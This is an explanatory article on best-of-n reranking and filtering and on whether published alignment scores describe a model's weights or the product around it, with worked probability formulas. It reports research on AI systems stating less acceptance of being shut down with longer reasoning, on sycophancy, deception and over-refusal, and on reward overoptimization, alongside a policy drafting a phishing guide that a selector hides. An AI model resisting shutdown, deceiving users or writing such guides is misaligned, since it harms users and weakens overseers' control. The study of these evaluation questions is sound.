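# Inference-time reranking and reported alignment scores

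## What reranking is and what an alignment score reports

Inference-time reranking is a way to improve the answers people get from a language model without changing the model itself. The developer has the model write several answers to the same prompt, scores each answer with a second model, and shows the user only the answer with the highest score. "Inference time" is the stage after training, when the model answers prompts. The most common form of reranking is best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of answers.

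Developers and outside testers also publish alignment scores, which represent how safely or honestly a model behaves, such as how often it helps with a harmful request. Reranking can improve these scores. But if a developer grades only the answers that reranking selected, it's unclear whether the score describes the language model, the product that contains the model and the selection step, or both.

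Chatbots give different replies to the same question because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and each run draws one answer from that distribution. Researchers call a language model viewed this way a policy. The term is useful here because it excludes the rest of a product, including the software that picks among drafts.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot, "My landlord won't return my deposit. How do I get into his email to prove he's lying?" The product uses best-of-4, so the policy writes four answers and a second model scores each one.

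| What the policy wrote | Score | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to help with the email, explains how to demand a list of deductions and go to small claims court | 0.7 | Shown to the tenant |
| Refuses in one line | 0.3 | Discarded |
| Sympathizes and suggests "gathering evidence", without saying how | 0.5 | Discarded |
| Explains how to send the landlord a fake login page | 0.2 | Discarded |

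The tenant is fictional, but the four scores come from a worked example in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The tenant sees a courteous, lawful reply and can't tell that the same policy also wrote a phishing guide a moment earlier. If the product had generated only one answer, the tenant might have received the phishing guide.

Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *ABoN*, write the procedure down formally. Call the prompt *x* and the policy π. The policy draws answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ from its distribution π(*x*), a scoring function *r* assigns each a number, and the system returns

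$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x, y),$$

which is just the answer with the largest score. The price is n runs of the policy for every prompt, plus the scoring. That is inference compute: the computation spent on producing an answer, which one can count in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), in money or in time. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library for training language models, the best-of-n tool (now deprecated) draws four answers by default. Much larger values turn up in research. Raman and colleagues note that n may have to reach 10,000 before best-of-n can compete with further training of the policy.

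The selector is whatever picks the draft. In the tenant's case it is a reward model, but it can also be a classifier, a vote, or another language model instructed to choose the best draft.

### Where the scores come from

A reward model is usually a language model retrained to output a single number instead of text. It is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". People may mark the answers, but often a machine does. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models partly on 270,000 pairs in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had chosen between the answers.

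Training adjusts the reward model until the difference between two scores predicts which answer the raters preferred. In the standard formula, the probability that answer *y*₁ beats answer *y*₂ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

If the tenant's scores are on this scale, the legal advice (0.7) has about a 60 percent probability of being preferred to the one-line refusal (0.3). That is a fairly weak preference, but best-of-n returns the highest-scoring response regardless of the margin.

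The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four scores would leave every prediction the same. A high score therefore means that an answer would probably be preferred to the others, but the answer may still be unacceptable. If all four drafts had been phishing guides, best-of-4 would have sent the tenant the one with the highest score. The reward model's preferences are also only an "imperfect proxy" for what the developer wants, in the words of Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*.

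Malik and colleagues' evaluation of reward models shows how much the selector contributes to a result. They had one small open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt in a set of tests that included mathematics, coding and factual recall. Then 113 reward models each ranked the answers, and the researchers calculated every result as if the top-ranked answer had been the model's actual response. This produced 113 sets of results for one policy, and the differences among them came entirely from the selectors. These results are reranked scores. A single-sample score is what the policy earns when it answers once, with no selection.

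### Methods that resemble reranking

Some products have parallel modes that run several attempts at once, and Lambert writes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use techniques related to best-of-n. Developers rarely say how these products choose among the attempts, so much of the public evidence is about related methods. Which findings apply to reranking depends on how each method works.

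Filtering is the technique closest to reranking. A filter checks a prompt or an answer against a fixed standard and, if it fails, blocks it or triggers a new attempt. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the filter is a model that returns a probability for whatever judgment the developer has specified, and ordinary program code turns that probability into "allow" or "block" at a chosen threshold. The filter in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) classifies both user prompts and model responses, and one variant classifies the response token by token as it is generated. Unlike best-of-n, a filter can reject every answer. It also doesn't separate better answers from worse ones among those that pass. For example, a phishing filter would block the fake login page but allow any of the tenant's other three answers, including the useless one.

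Majority voting needs no reward model. The policy answers the same problem many times, and the system returns the most common answer. This suits arithmetic, where correct answers match. It doesn't work for tasks like writing a letter of advice about a deposit, because the letters will almost never match word for word.

A developer can also use the extra compute on one long answer, by letting the policy write out intermediate reasoning before it replies. This may take as much compute as best-of-16, but the result still counts as a single-sample score because the policy answers only once and no alternative drafts are discarded.

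Rejection sampling, the remaining related method, uses the same steps as best-of-n but adds training. The developer generates several answers per prompt, scores them with a reward model, and trains the policy on the highest-scoring ones. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the well-known models trained this way. Training changes the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how the policy behaves, so any improvement remains even when the policy answers only once. Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged, so without the selector the tenant again gets one of the four answers at random.

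### What an alignment score counts

There are different kinds of alignment score. The simplest is a violation rate, the share of answers that break a written standard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, also called AILuminate, is a public example from an industry consortium. Testers prompt a system on twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice, and evaluator models mark which responses are violations. Most grades compare the system with a reference that MLCommons built from two small open models. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference, but "Excellent" requires violations in fewer than 0.1 percent of responses.

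A policy that refused every request would score very well on violation rate. Developers therefore tend to report over-refusal as well, meaning how often the model declines a harmless request. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document accompanying the release, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and low over-refusal on benign ones. OpenAI likewise described GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

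Other scores concern honesty. Testers may count how often a model deceives, or how often it is sycophantic, agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion to please them. Anthropic's automated alignment assessment combines deception and other misaligned behavior, such as cooperating with a user who wants to misuse the model, into one overall score.

A preference win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins when someone picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, one from that model and one from a baseline. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, favor this measure partly because it is close to how developers train and evaluate reward models. For the same reason, one would expect a reward-model selector to look better on this measure than on others.

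The judge is whoever grades the answers, either a person or, increasingly, another model. It needs to be separate from the selector. If the reward model that picked the answers also grades them, the score will tend to rise with n whether or not the answers improve. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) separates the two for this reason, after an experiment on school mathematics problems in which the selector's score kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell.

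### Two meanings of "model"

Row labels in a results table can be ambiguous because "model" can mean either the weights or the product that a customer reaches through an app or a programming interface. A model-level score describes the policy alone, while a system-level score describes the whole product, including its selectors and filters.

MLCommons has reported results in separate tables for "Bare Models", which have no external guardrails, and "AI Systems", which may include filters and other moderation. In an early set of AILuminate results, it rated Mistral Large 24.11 "Fair" through its ordinary interface and "Good" with output moderation added. This is evidence about filtering, not reranking, but both raise the same labeling problem. A reader who sees only "Mistral Large: Good" will credit the weights with an improvement that came from moderation.

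Adding components around a model does not always help it block harmful prompts. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) uses a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails as baselines. On one test, the model alone blocked 69 percent of harmful prompts, while NeMo Guardrails running the same model blocked 52 percent.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, shows that it can be unclear whether "alignment" describes a model's weights or the product built on them. Anthropic sells the same weights under two names. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and goes to a small group of customers, while Fable 5 is for everyone and has classifiers that pass certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic assessed the alignment of Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same, which treats alignment as a property of the weights.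 But Anthropic also reported in the system card that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said that changes to the system prompt of claude.ai (the standing instructions that the product gives the model) had largely dealt with the problem, and that a fix in training was still to come. Good behavior in those conversations therefore depended partly on the product.

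Capability testers had the same difficulty. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in about 8 percent of its tasks and published a blended score under the name Fable 5. The testing company Vals AI calculated its results with and without the switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, gives Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 could step in and 55.56 percent when every refusal counted as a failure.

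Reranking is more complicated than these cases. When Opus 4.8 responds in place of Fable 5, a different model writes the text. In best-of-n, the policy writes all the text the judge reads, and the selector only chooses which response the judge sees. A developer can therefore argue with some justification that a reranked score is the model's own, though a critic can answer that the model also wrote the phishing guide.

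### The four questions

The dispute involves four questions, the most familiar of which is whether reported scores are comparable. If one developer reports a violation rate under best-of-16 and a rival reports a single-sample rate, their ranking in a table may reflect differences in selection procedure more than differences between the policies.

Generating sixteen drafts takes about sixteen times as much compute as generating one. If a paper doesn't disclose the number of drafts, n, readers can't tell whether a better score came from better training or from generating more drafts, or whether ordinary customers get the setting that produced the score.

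Selection also hides flaws in the policy. The policy still produces answers like the discarded ones, and these can reach people if someone runs the weights without the selector or if the selector makes a mistake. How much this matters depends on who can run the policy alone and how often the selector fails.

The remaining question is whether a developer who publishes a reranked score should also state the value of n, describe the selector, and report the single-sample score next to the reranked one.

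## Arguments over what an alignment score should describe

A developer who discloses everything about its selection step still has to choose which score to report as the main one. Some critics want the score of the product people use, including the selector, while others want the score of the weights alone. A newer proposal is to replace the single number with a plot of the score against inference compute.

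Participants in this debate rarely mention reward models. The debate developed around OpenAI's "pro" models, which may or may not use reward models. Most of it also concerns dangerous capabilities, such as skill at biology or hacking, and some of the arguments change when applied to alignment.

### Score the product

In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, a slower and more expensive version of its o3 model, to subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI published no separate safety results for o3-pro and referred readers to the o3 system card, since both products used the same underlying model.

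Miles Brundage, who had earlier led policy research at OpenAI, objected, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes him at length in *o3 turns pro*. Brundage's main point was that the documents are called system cards because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He suspected that o3-pro belonged at the same risk level as o3, and he could accept skipping the full assessment if OpenAI gave its reasons. But the habit bothered him because later launches would involve stronger models.

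Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed and suggested that OpenAI might have said its o3 tests already covered higher levels of compute, or that it had tested o3-pro and found no difference that mattered. He thought the second was likely but still wanted to see "o3-pro on those charts". He had made a related complaint in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, that the card for that earlier model described a substantially weaker version than the one OpenAI released.

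The best argument for testing o3-pro's alignment separately is that OpenAI tested o3-pro itself when it wanted to show the benefit of the extra compute. OpenAI said expert reviewers consistently preferred o3-pro to o3, and it ran a reliability test in which the model had to answer correctly four times out of four. If the extra compute changes the answers enough for OpenAI to advertise the difference, it could also change how safe or honest they are. Reports on this conflicted. The economist Tyler Cowen reported that o3-pro hallucinated far less than other models, but an independent benchmark of invented facts showed very little improvement over o3, and the o3 system card couldn't resolve the disagreement.

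One objection is that a product's score goes out of date easily. The developer can lower n or swap the selector without changing the weights, and customers may never find out. Developers can mostly address this by publishing the date and settings with the score.

Brundage's argument is harder to apply to alignment than to capabilities. Extra compute tends to make a model look more dangerous on a capability test, so testing the full product is the stricter choice there. On an alignment test, testing the full product usually makes the results look better, because a decent selector discards the worst drafts. A developer could quote Brundage's principle, publish only the reranked violation rate, and leave out how often the policy writes phishing guides. His argument is a good reason to add the product's score to a safety report, but not to remove the policy's score.

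Mowshowitz was less strict in *GPT 5.5* (2026), accepting that OpenAI need not test the Pro version separately in most cases. He still objected to an uneven comparison on a test of biochemistry knowledge. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 31 percent, GPT-5.5 32 percent and GPT-5.5 Pro 39 percent, but OpenAI's chart had no figure for GPT-5.4 Pro, so readers couldn't tell whether the Pro product had improved.

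### Score the weights

The case for scoring the policy alone starts from the fact that a selector is separate software, so anyone who downloads or steals the weights can leave it out. Paying customers may not get it either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, developers could use the thinking model directly through the API, while ChatGPT offered the same model in a setting with parallel compute, called gpt-5-thinking-pro. A company that built its own chatbot on the thinking model would have received one draft of each answer and shown it to its users.

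A developer also risks counting one safeguard twice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for handling severe risks, lists several claims a developer might make to show that a misaligned model won't cause harm. One is "value alignment", meaning that the model consistently applies human values in new situations and shows few signs of deception or scheming. Another is system oversight, meaning that people and other AI systems catch and stop harmful actions. A selector that discards bad drafts fits better under oversight. If a developer cited a reranked score as evidence of good values and then listed the selector as an extra layer of protection, the same software would support both claims.

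OpenAI treated the weights as the thing to assess in its practice with o3-pro, and Anthropic did the same when it drew conclusions about Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Neither company has argued that reranked scores should never count.

Someone who wants to count reranked scores can reply that a selector can't choose a good answer unless the policy writes one. How much credit the policy deserves depends on how it fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts:

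$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when the model keeps picking the same wrong option, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers generally sampled at least 30 answers per question, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected. They note that resampling often fixes inconsistent failures. A selector can help with these if it recognizes the better answer, but it can't fix a failure that appears in every draft.

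A large gain from reranking shows that the policy can produce safe answers. But people usually want an alignment score to describe what a model does when nobody is screening its answers, and for that purpose the discarded answers matter as much as the chosen one.

### From a safe model to a safe parallel mode

Developers can also use the focus on weights to justify testing less. If the weights are safe, the reasoning goes, then every product built on them is safe too. Spelled out, the argument for skipping separate tests of a parallel mode has two premises:

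1. The model is safe under any scaffold. (A scaffold is software that calls the model and handles its answers. "Any" includes one that an attacker designed.)
2. A parallel mode is a scaffold around the same model.

The conclusion that the parallel mode is safe follows from the premises, and the second premise is true of a mode that uses the same weights. Whether the argument is sound therefore depends on the first premise, which is a claim about the worst case.

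For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tries to establish something close to it. Under version 2 of the framework, testers use the highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They may also fine-tune (further train) the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. A model that still can't help with a weapon under those conditions probably can't do so in a parallel mode either. OpenAI still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better scaffolds. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

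An ordinary alignment score, such as a violation rate, is an average over a set of prompts, usually with the model in its normal settings. Suppose a policy violates the standard once in 1,000 answers, about the level where MLCommons' "Excellent" grade begins, and the risk is the same on every attempt. Someone who samples 1,000 answers and keeps the worst has a 63 percent chance of getting a violation. The average is accurate, but it can't support a claim about every possible scaffold.

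Because a commercial parallel mode doesn't select for the worst answer, the conclusion could rest on the weaker premise that the selector doesn't favor unsafe answers. If the selector picks one draft without regard to safety, the violation rate is the same as for a single answer. The premise seems reasonable for many selectors, but testers have to check it on the selector itself. For example, if a policy refuses a harmful request in 15 drafts and complies in one, a selector trained to reward complete, detailed answers might choose the one that complies.

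Modes that merge several drafts need a further check, because the merged answer can contain a combination found in none of the drafts. OpenAI has since described its single-answer results as "strong proxies" for a parallel mode, which is a more modest claim than the deduction above and one that experiments can test.

### Plot the score against compute

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, set out a different approach in a June 2026 essay, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, and in a talk of the same title at ICML, a machine learning conference. Brown writes in the abstract that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety. Longer reasoning, scaffolds and teams of agents all improve performance as people spend more on inference. Brown proposes plotting performance against compute, measured in tokens, cost or time, and wants preparedness frameworks to account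 for realistic high-compute use.

According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a single score at a fixed budget is enough for most purposes if scores level off at a fairly low level of spending. If scores keep climbing, a single score is less useful, and a curve of scores against spending is worth reporting. The UK's AI Security Institute makes the same point about capability, describing a score as only a lower bound if the curve is still rising when testing stops.

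For reranking, a report could plot the alignment score against n, the number of responses sampled per prompt. The curve would give the score at n = 1 for people who want to score the weights, and the score at the product's own n for people who want to score the product. Readers could also see whether a product's good result depends on a large n, which takes more compute.

Brown's essay also raises the question of what compute budget safety tests should use. For dangerous capabilities, the largest realistic budget is a fairly clear choice, because if skill rises with compute, a test at that budget also covers the smaller ones. For alignment, testing at a single budget is enough only if alignment improves or worsens steadily as compute grows.

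### Why alignment may not follow the same curve

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish capabilities from propensities, which are a model's systematic tendencies, such as sycophancy or aversion to risk. (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) prefers "propensity" to "alignment" as the less loaded term.) More of a capability helps, or at least does no harm. The standard formula for the probability of success on a task is

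$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. As θ rises, so does *P*.

With a propensity, a model can have too much or too little. The researchers therefore give each task a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ, and multiply two such curves together:

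$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and *A* scales the hill-shaped curve so that it peaks at 1. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so both miss the best option. Similarly, a chatbot can be so incautious that it writes the tenant's phishing page, or so cautious that it refuses to explain small claims court.

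The formula's horizontal axis is the strength of the tendency, not the amount of compute, so experiments have to establish whether extra compute moves a model toward the peak or past it. The available experiments mostly vary how long a model reasons before giving one answer, which is closely related to reranking, and their results conflict.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a model on long texts from which it had to piece together a harmful purpose. As reasoning effort increased, the share of safe responses rose from 7 percent to 60 and then 76 percent, and failures to identify the harm fell from 72.7 percent to 13 percent. Safety here depended partly on the skill of working out what the user was really asking for, so it isn't surprising that it improved with more reasoning, as a capability would.

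In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how they felt about being unplugged in favor of a better assistant. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72 to 76 percent for OpenAI's o3, and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1. The questionnaire measured stated attitudes, which may not predict what a model would do, and trends on most of the other safety tasks were flat or noisy. Still, a developer who tested Sonnet 4 only with reasoning switched off would have published a better score than the model gets with longer reasoning.

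Honesty can also suffer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), longer thinking led models to attempt more questions, which resulted in more hallucinations. In one example, the reasoning of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b started out uncertain but led to a confident answer that had no basis.

Delay can itself be dangerous. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight models on navigation in a simulated world that kept moving while they computed each decision. Raising reasoning effort from the default to the highest setting barely changed how often they completed the task, but collisions rose from 40.7 to 62 per episode. Several of the models made more progress with each decision but took too long to reach it.

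Reranking should behave differently from all of these, because it doesn't change what the policy generates. The shape of the curve depends heavily on what the selector rewards. If the selector rewards caution, raising n might first remove the phishing guides and then start replacing useful legal advice with refusals, while the violation rate keeps improving. A violation curve should therefore be reported alongside an over-refusal curve.

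All this weakens the case for testing alignment only at the largest budget. A model can be safe at the top setting and unsafe at a lower one, or the reverse. Gema and colleagues recommend testing across the full range of reasoning lengths. The equivalent for reranking would be to test each value of n available to customers, plus a single answer with no selector. This takes more work than one test, but a few values of n are enough, and the single-sample result is needed anyway.

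### Different decisions need different scores

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict how their surroundings will change, treats an evaluation as a test of a specific claim instead of a search for one safety score for the whole model. A test might support the claim that a model reliably forecasts where pedestrians will be for up to three seconds on unfamiliar city routes, but that wouldn't establish that the car is safe. Alignment scores would benefit from the same approach because people use them to make quite different decisions.

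Two hypothetical policies each violate a standard in 5 percent of single answers. The consistent policy always fails on the same 5 percent of harmful requests and never fails on the rest. The erratic policy has a 5 percent chance of failing each time it answers any request. In this example, each policy gives four answers to every request, and a selector can always tell a violation from a safe answer.

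| Policy | Violation rate, one answer | Violation rate, safest of four | Violation rate, worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Erratic | 5% | 0.0006% | 18.5% |

A company choosing a chatbot for its customers should look at the "safest of four" column if the product works that way. The erratic policy is far better in that column, and the single-sample score would not show this. The company also needs the over-refusal rate and the price, both measured at the same setting. For this decision, Brundage is right that the score should describe what people will use.

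A reranked score alone makes it hard to judge a training method because it mixes the effect of training with the effect of the selector. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the selector alone changed the results. The single-sample score avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish the two policies in the table. A curve of scores across values of n can distinguish them, as long as the researcher uses the same selector and the same values of n for both methods. The curve would also show when a training method's benefit disappears at n = 4 because the selector was already filtering out the failures that training removed.

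A developer deciding whether to release weights can't rely on the selector, so a reranked score from its own product has almost no bearing on the decision. The developer should start with the single-sample score. The "worst of four" column is also relevant, because some of the people who download the weights will try repeatedly for one particular harmful answer. With 100 attempts, they would get it from the erratic policy 99.4 percent of the time, while the consistent policy would still refuse 95 percent of such requests however often they asked. They could also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, so the developer should test for that before release.

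## What probability theory says about reranked scores

The "safest of four" figures in the last section assumed a selector that never makes a mistake. A few formulas extend these figures to other values of n and to the imperfect selectors in real products. The formulas also show that readers can infer little about the policy when a developer reports only a reranked score.

### The best of n against one fresh answer

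Suppose a best-of-n system competes with a rival that draws a single answer from the same policy. To find how often the system's answer gets the higher score from its own reward model, consider all n + 1 answers together. They come from the same distribution, so if no two scores are equal, each answer has the same chance of being the highest. The rival's answer comes out on top with probability 1/(n + 1), and the system wins the rest of the time:

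$$P(\text{best of } n \text{ wins}) = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Without ties, the highest-reward response of n samples beats a single new sample from the same model with probability n/(n+1), as judged by the same reward. That is 80 percent for n = 4 and 94 percent for n = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that no best-of-n system can exceed this rate on its own reward. Ties lower the rate because each counts as half a win.

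The calculation does not depend on the quality of the reward model. If the model scored answers at random, best-of-16 would still outscore a single draft 94 percent of the time, but users would get answers no better than a single draft.

Ties are very common in safety tests, since many judges give only two grades, acceptable or violation. Let *q* be the share of acceptable answers when the policy answers once, and *s* the share after reranking. With ties counted as half a win, the reranked system's win rate against a single answer is

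$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(s - q).$$

If the policy violates the standard 5 percent of the time and reranking removes every violation, then *q* = 0.95, *s* = 1, and the win rate is 52.5 percent. A developer could truthfully report that the same best-of-16 system wins 94 percent of comparisons on the reward model's scores or 52.5 percent on the judge's grades.

### How far reranking moves the policy

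Researchers often report how much the reranked answers differ from the policy's usual ones, and the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If best-of-n returns an answer *y* with probability πₙ(*y*) and the policy writes it in one try with probability π(*y*), the divergence is the average of log(πₙ(*y*)/π(*y*)) over the answers best-of-n returns. It is zero when reranking changes nothing, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

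To work it out for best-of-n, give each answer a percentile *u*, the share of the policy's answers that score lower. A single answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n falls below a given percentile *u* only if all n answers do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. Its probability density is therefore *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the factor by which selection has made an answer at that percentile more likely. Averaging the logarithm of the factor gives

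$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats. For n = 10,000 it is only 8.2, since the logarithm grows so slowly.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. It is accurate only when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice among the n drafts, even if every distinct answer has its own score. In their simplest example, a policy has two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula also overstated the divergence on prompts with short, predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" The same should happen when a policy refuses harmful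 requests with one stock sentence.

A small divergence suggests that the reranked system has kept most of the policy's abilities. It doesn't show that the answers got safer, because always picking the lowest-scoring answer produces the same divergence as always picking the highest-scoring one.

For safety, a more useful number from the derivation is the maximum of the factor *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, which is n. Best-of-n therefore can't show any answer more than n times as often as the policy generates it. If a policy generates a phishing guide once in 10,000 tries, best-of-16 will show one at most 16 times in 10,000, even if the selector always ranks phishing guides highest. The limit grows with n, so it offers little protection when n is large.

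### How selection hides a weak policy

Suppose the selector picks an acceptable answer whenever there is one. If each of the *n* drafts fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the user sees a bad answer only when all of them fail, which has probability *p*ⁿ.

With best-of-16, a policy that fails half the time on every prompt has a violation rate of one in 65,536, or 0.0015 percent. A policy that fails 5 percent of the time and answers only once has a reported rate more than 3,000 times higher, even though each of its drafts is ten times less likely to be bad. The weaker policy needs only five drafts to get below 5 percent, and with ten it would get below the 0.1 percent that MLCommons requires for its "Excellent" grade.

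Most policies fail more on some prompts than on others. The reranked rate is then the average of *p*ⁿ over the prompts, where *p* is the failure rate on each prompt. This can be far higher than the average failure rate raised to the power n. Besides the erratic and consistent policies from the last section, the table includes the policy that fails half the time and a mixed policy that always fails on 1 percent of prompts, fails half the time on another 8 percent, and is safe on the rest.

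| n | Half the time on every prompt | Erratic: 5% of the time on every prompt | Consistent: always on 5% of prompts | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.25% | 5% | 3% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.0006% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 0.39% | under 0.000001% | 5% | 1.03% |
| 16 | 0.0015% | under 0.000001% | 5% | 1.00% |

The mixed policy falls between the erratic and consistent ones. Its failure rate drops quickly and then levels off at 1 percent, the share of prompts on which every draft fails. With a good selector, the level where the curve flattens estimates how many failures more sampling can't fix.

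Policies with very different single-sample violation rates can have the same reranked score. Suppose a developer reports a violation rate of 0.1 percent under best-of-16, and the selector is perfect. The policy might always fail on 0.1 percent of prompts and never on the others, so that its single-sample rate is also 0.1 percent. Or it might fail 65 percent of the time on every prompt, because 0.65 to the power 16 is about 0.001. Any rate in between is also possible. If the developer doesn't report n either, almost any policy could have produced the score.

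### Filters that make mistakes

Real selectors let some bad answers through. The easiest case to calculate is filtering with resampling until an answer passes. Suppose the filter accepts a bad answer with probability *a* and a good one with probability *g*, and the policy writes bad answers with probability *p*. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted answers that are bad is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)g}.$$

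A policy that fails 5 percent of the time produces 50 bad answers and 950 good ones per 1,000. A filter that accepts 10 percent of bad answers and 95 percent of good ones would accept 5 of the bad answers and about 902 of the good ones, so 0.55 percent of the accepted answers would be bad. If the policy fails half the time, the same filter gives 9.5 percent, so unlike the perfect selector, it leaves a large gap between the two policies.

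The formula doesn't contain the number of attempts. An answer that passes on the fiftieth try is as likely to be bad as one that passes on the first, so allowing more attempts can't reduce the share of passing answers that are bad. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of how to choose training examples for mathematics, derives the same result for a checker that accepts every correct answer.

Retrying leaves fewer prompts unanswered, which can raise the violation rate. With one attempt, the policy that fails half the time gives a good answer on 47.5 percent of prompts and a bad one on 5 percent, and the filter blocks the rest. With unlimited attempts, the system answers every prompt, and 9.5 percent of the answers are bad. If the evaluator counts a blocked prompt as safe, the reported violation rate nearly doubles even though the policy and the filter are the same.

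Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on code. Models wrote programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and the researchers then ran a larger set of hidden tests to check whether it worked. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones, as the formula predicts for a higher *p*. Several of the weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

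Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each faulty program. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free, and was zero for some weak models. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. So although the share of passing programs that are wrong stays constant for any one prompt, it can rise across a whole test as more attempts are allowed. These results concern bugs, so the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to safety, but the reasoning does apply to a harmful request on which the policy usually fails.

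A test with few attempts may give little warning of the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares a real checker with one that never accepts a wrong answer but is otherwise the same. The real checker's success rate is lower by at most the number of attempts times its average rate of accepting wrong answers. If that rate is 0.1 percent, the shortfall is at most 0.4 percentage points at four attempts, but at 1,000 attempts the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the shortfall. Running the checker again on the same answer helps less than an independent check would, because the two verdicts are related. For example, a filter that mistakes a phishing guide for a computer security lesson will probably make the same mistake on the second run.

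Users can retry as well. Against the better of the two filtered systems, where 0.55 percent of answers are bad, someone who asks 100 times gets at least one bad answer with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0055)^{100} \approx 0.42,$$

if the tries are independent. Against the system with a 9.5 percent bad share, success is practically certain. Independence is a strong assumption here. If the bad answers all come from a few prompts that defeat the filter every time, repeating a prompt helps no more than it does against the consistent policy.

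### Why a larger n can make answers worse

In best-of-n, the score an answer needs to win rises with n, whereas a filter's threshold stays fixed. Eventually, most winning answers are ones the reward model scored incorrectly. This is overoptimization, which also appeared in the school mathematics experiment described earlier.

Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except one terrible answer, to which it gives the top score. If the policy writes that answer once in 10,000 tries on average, the reward model would look almost perfect in an ordinary accuracy test. Best-of-16 would return the terrible answer 0.16 percent of the time, and best-of-10,000 would return it 63 percent of the time.

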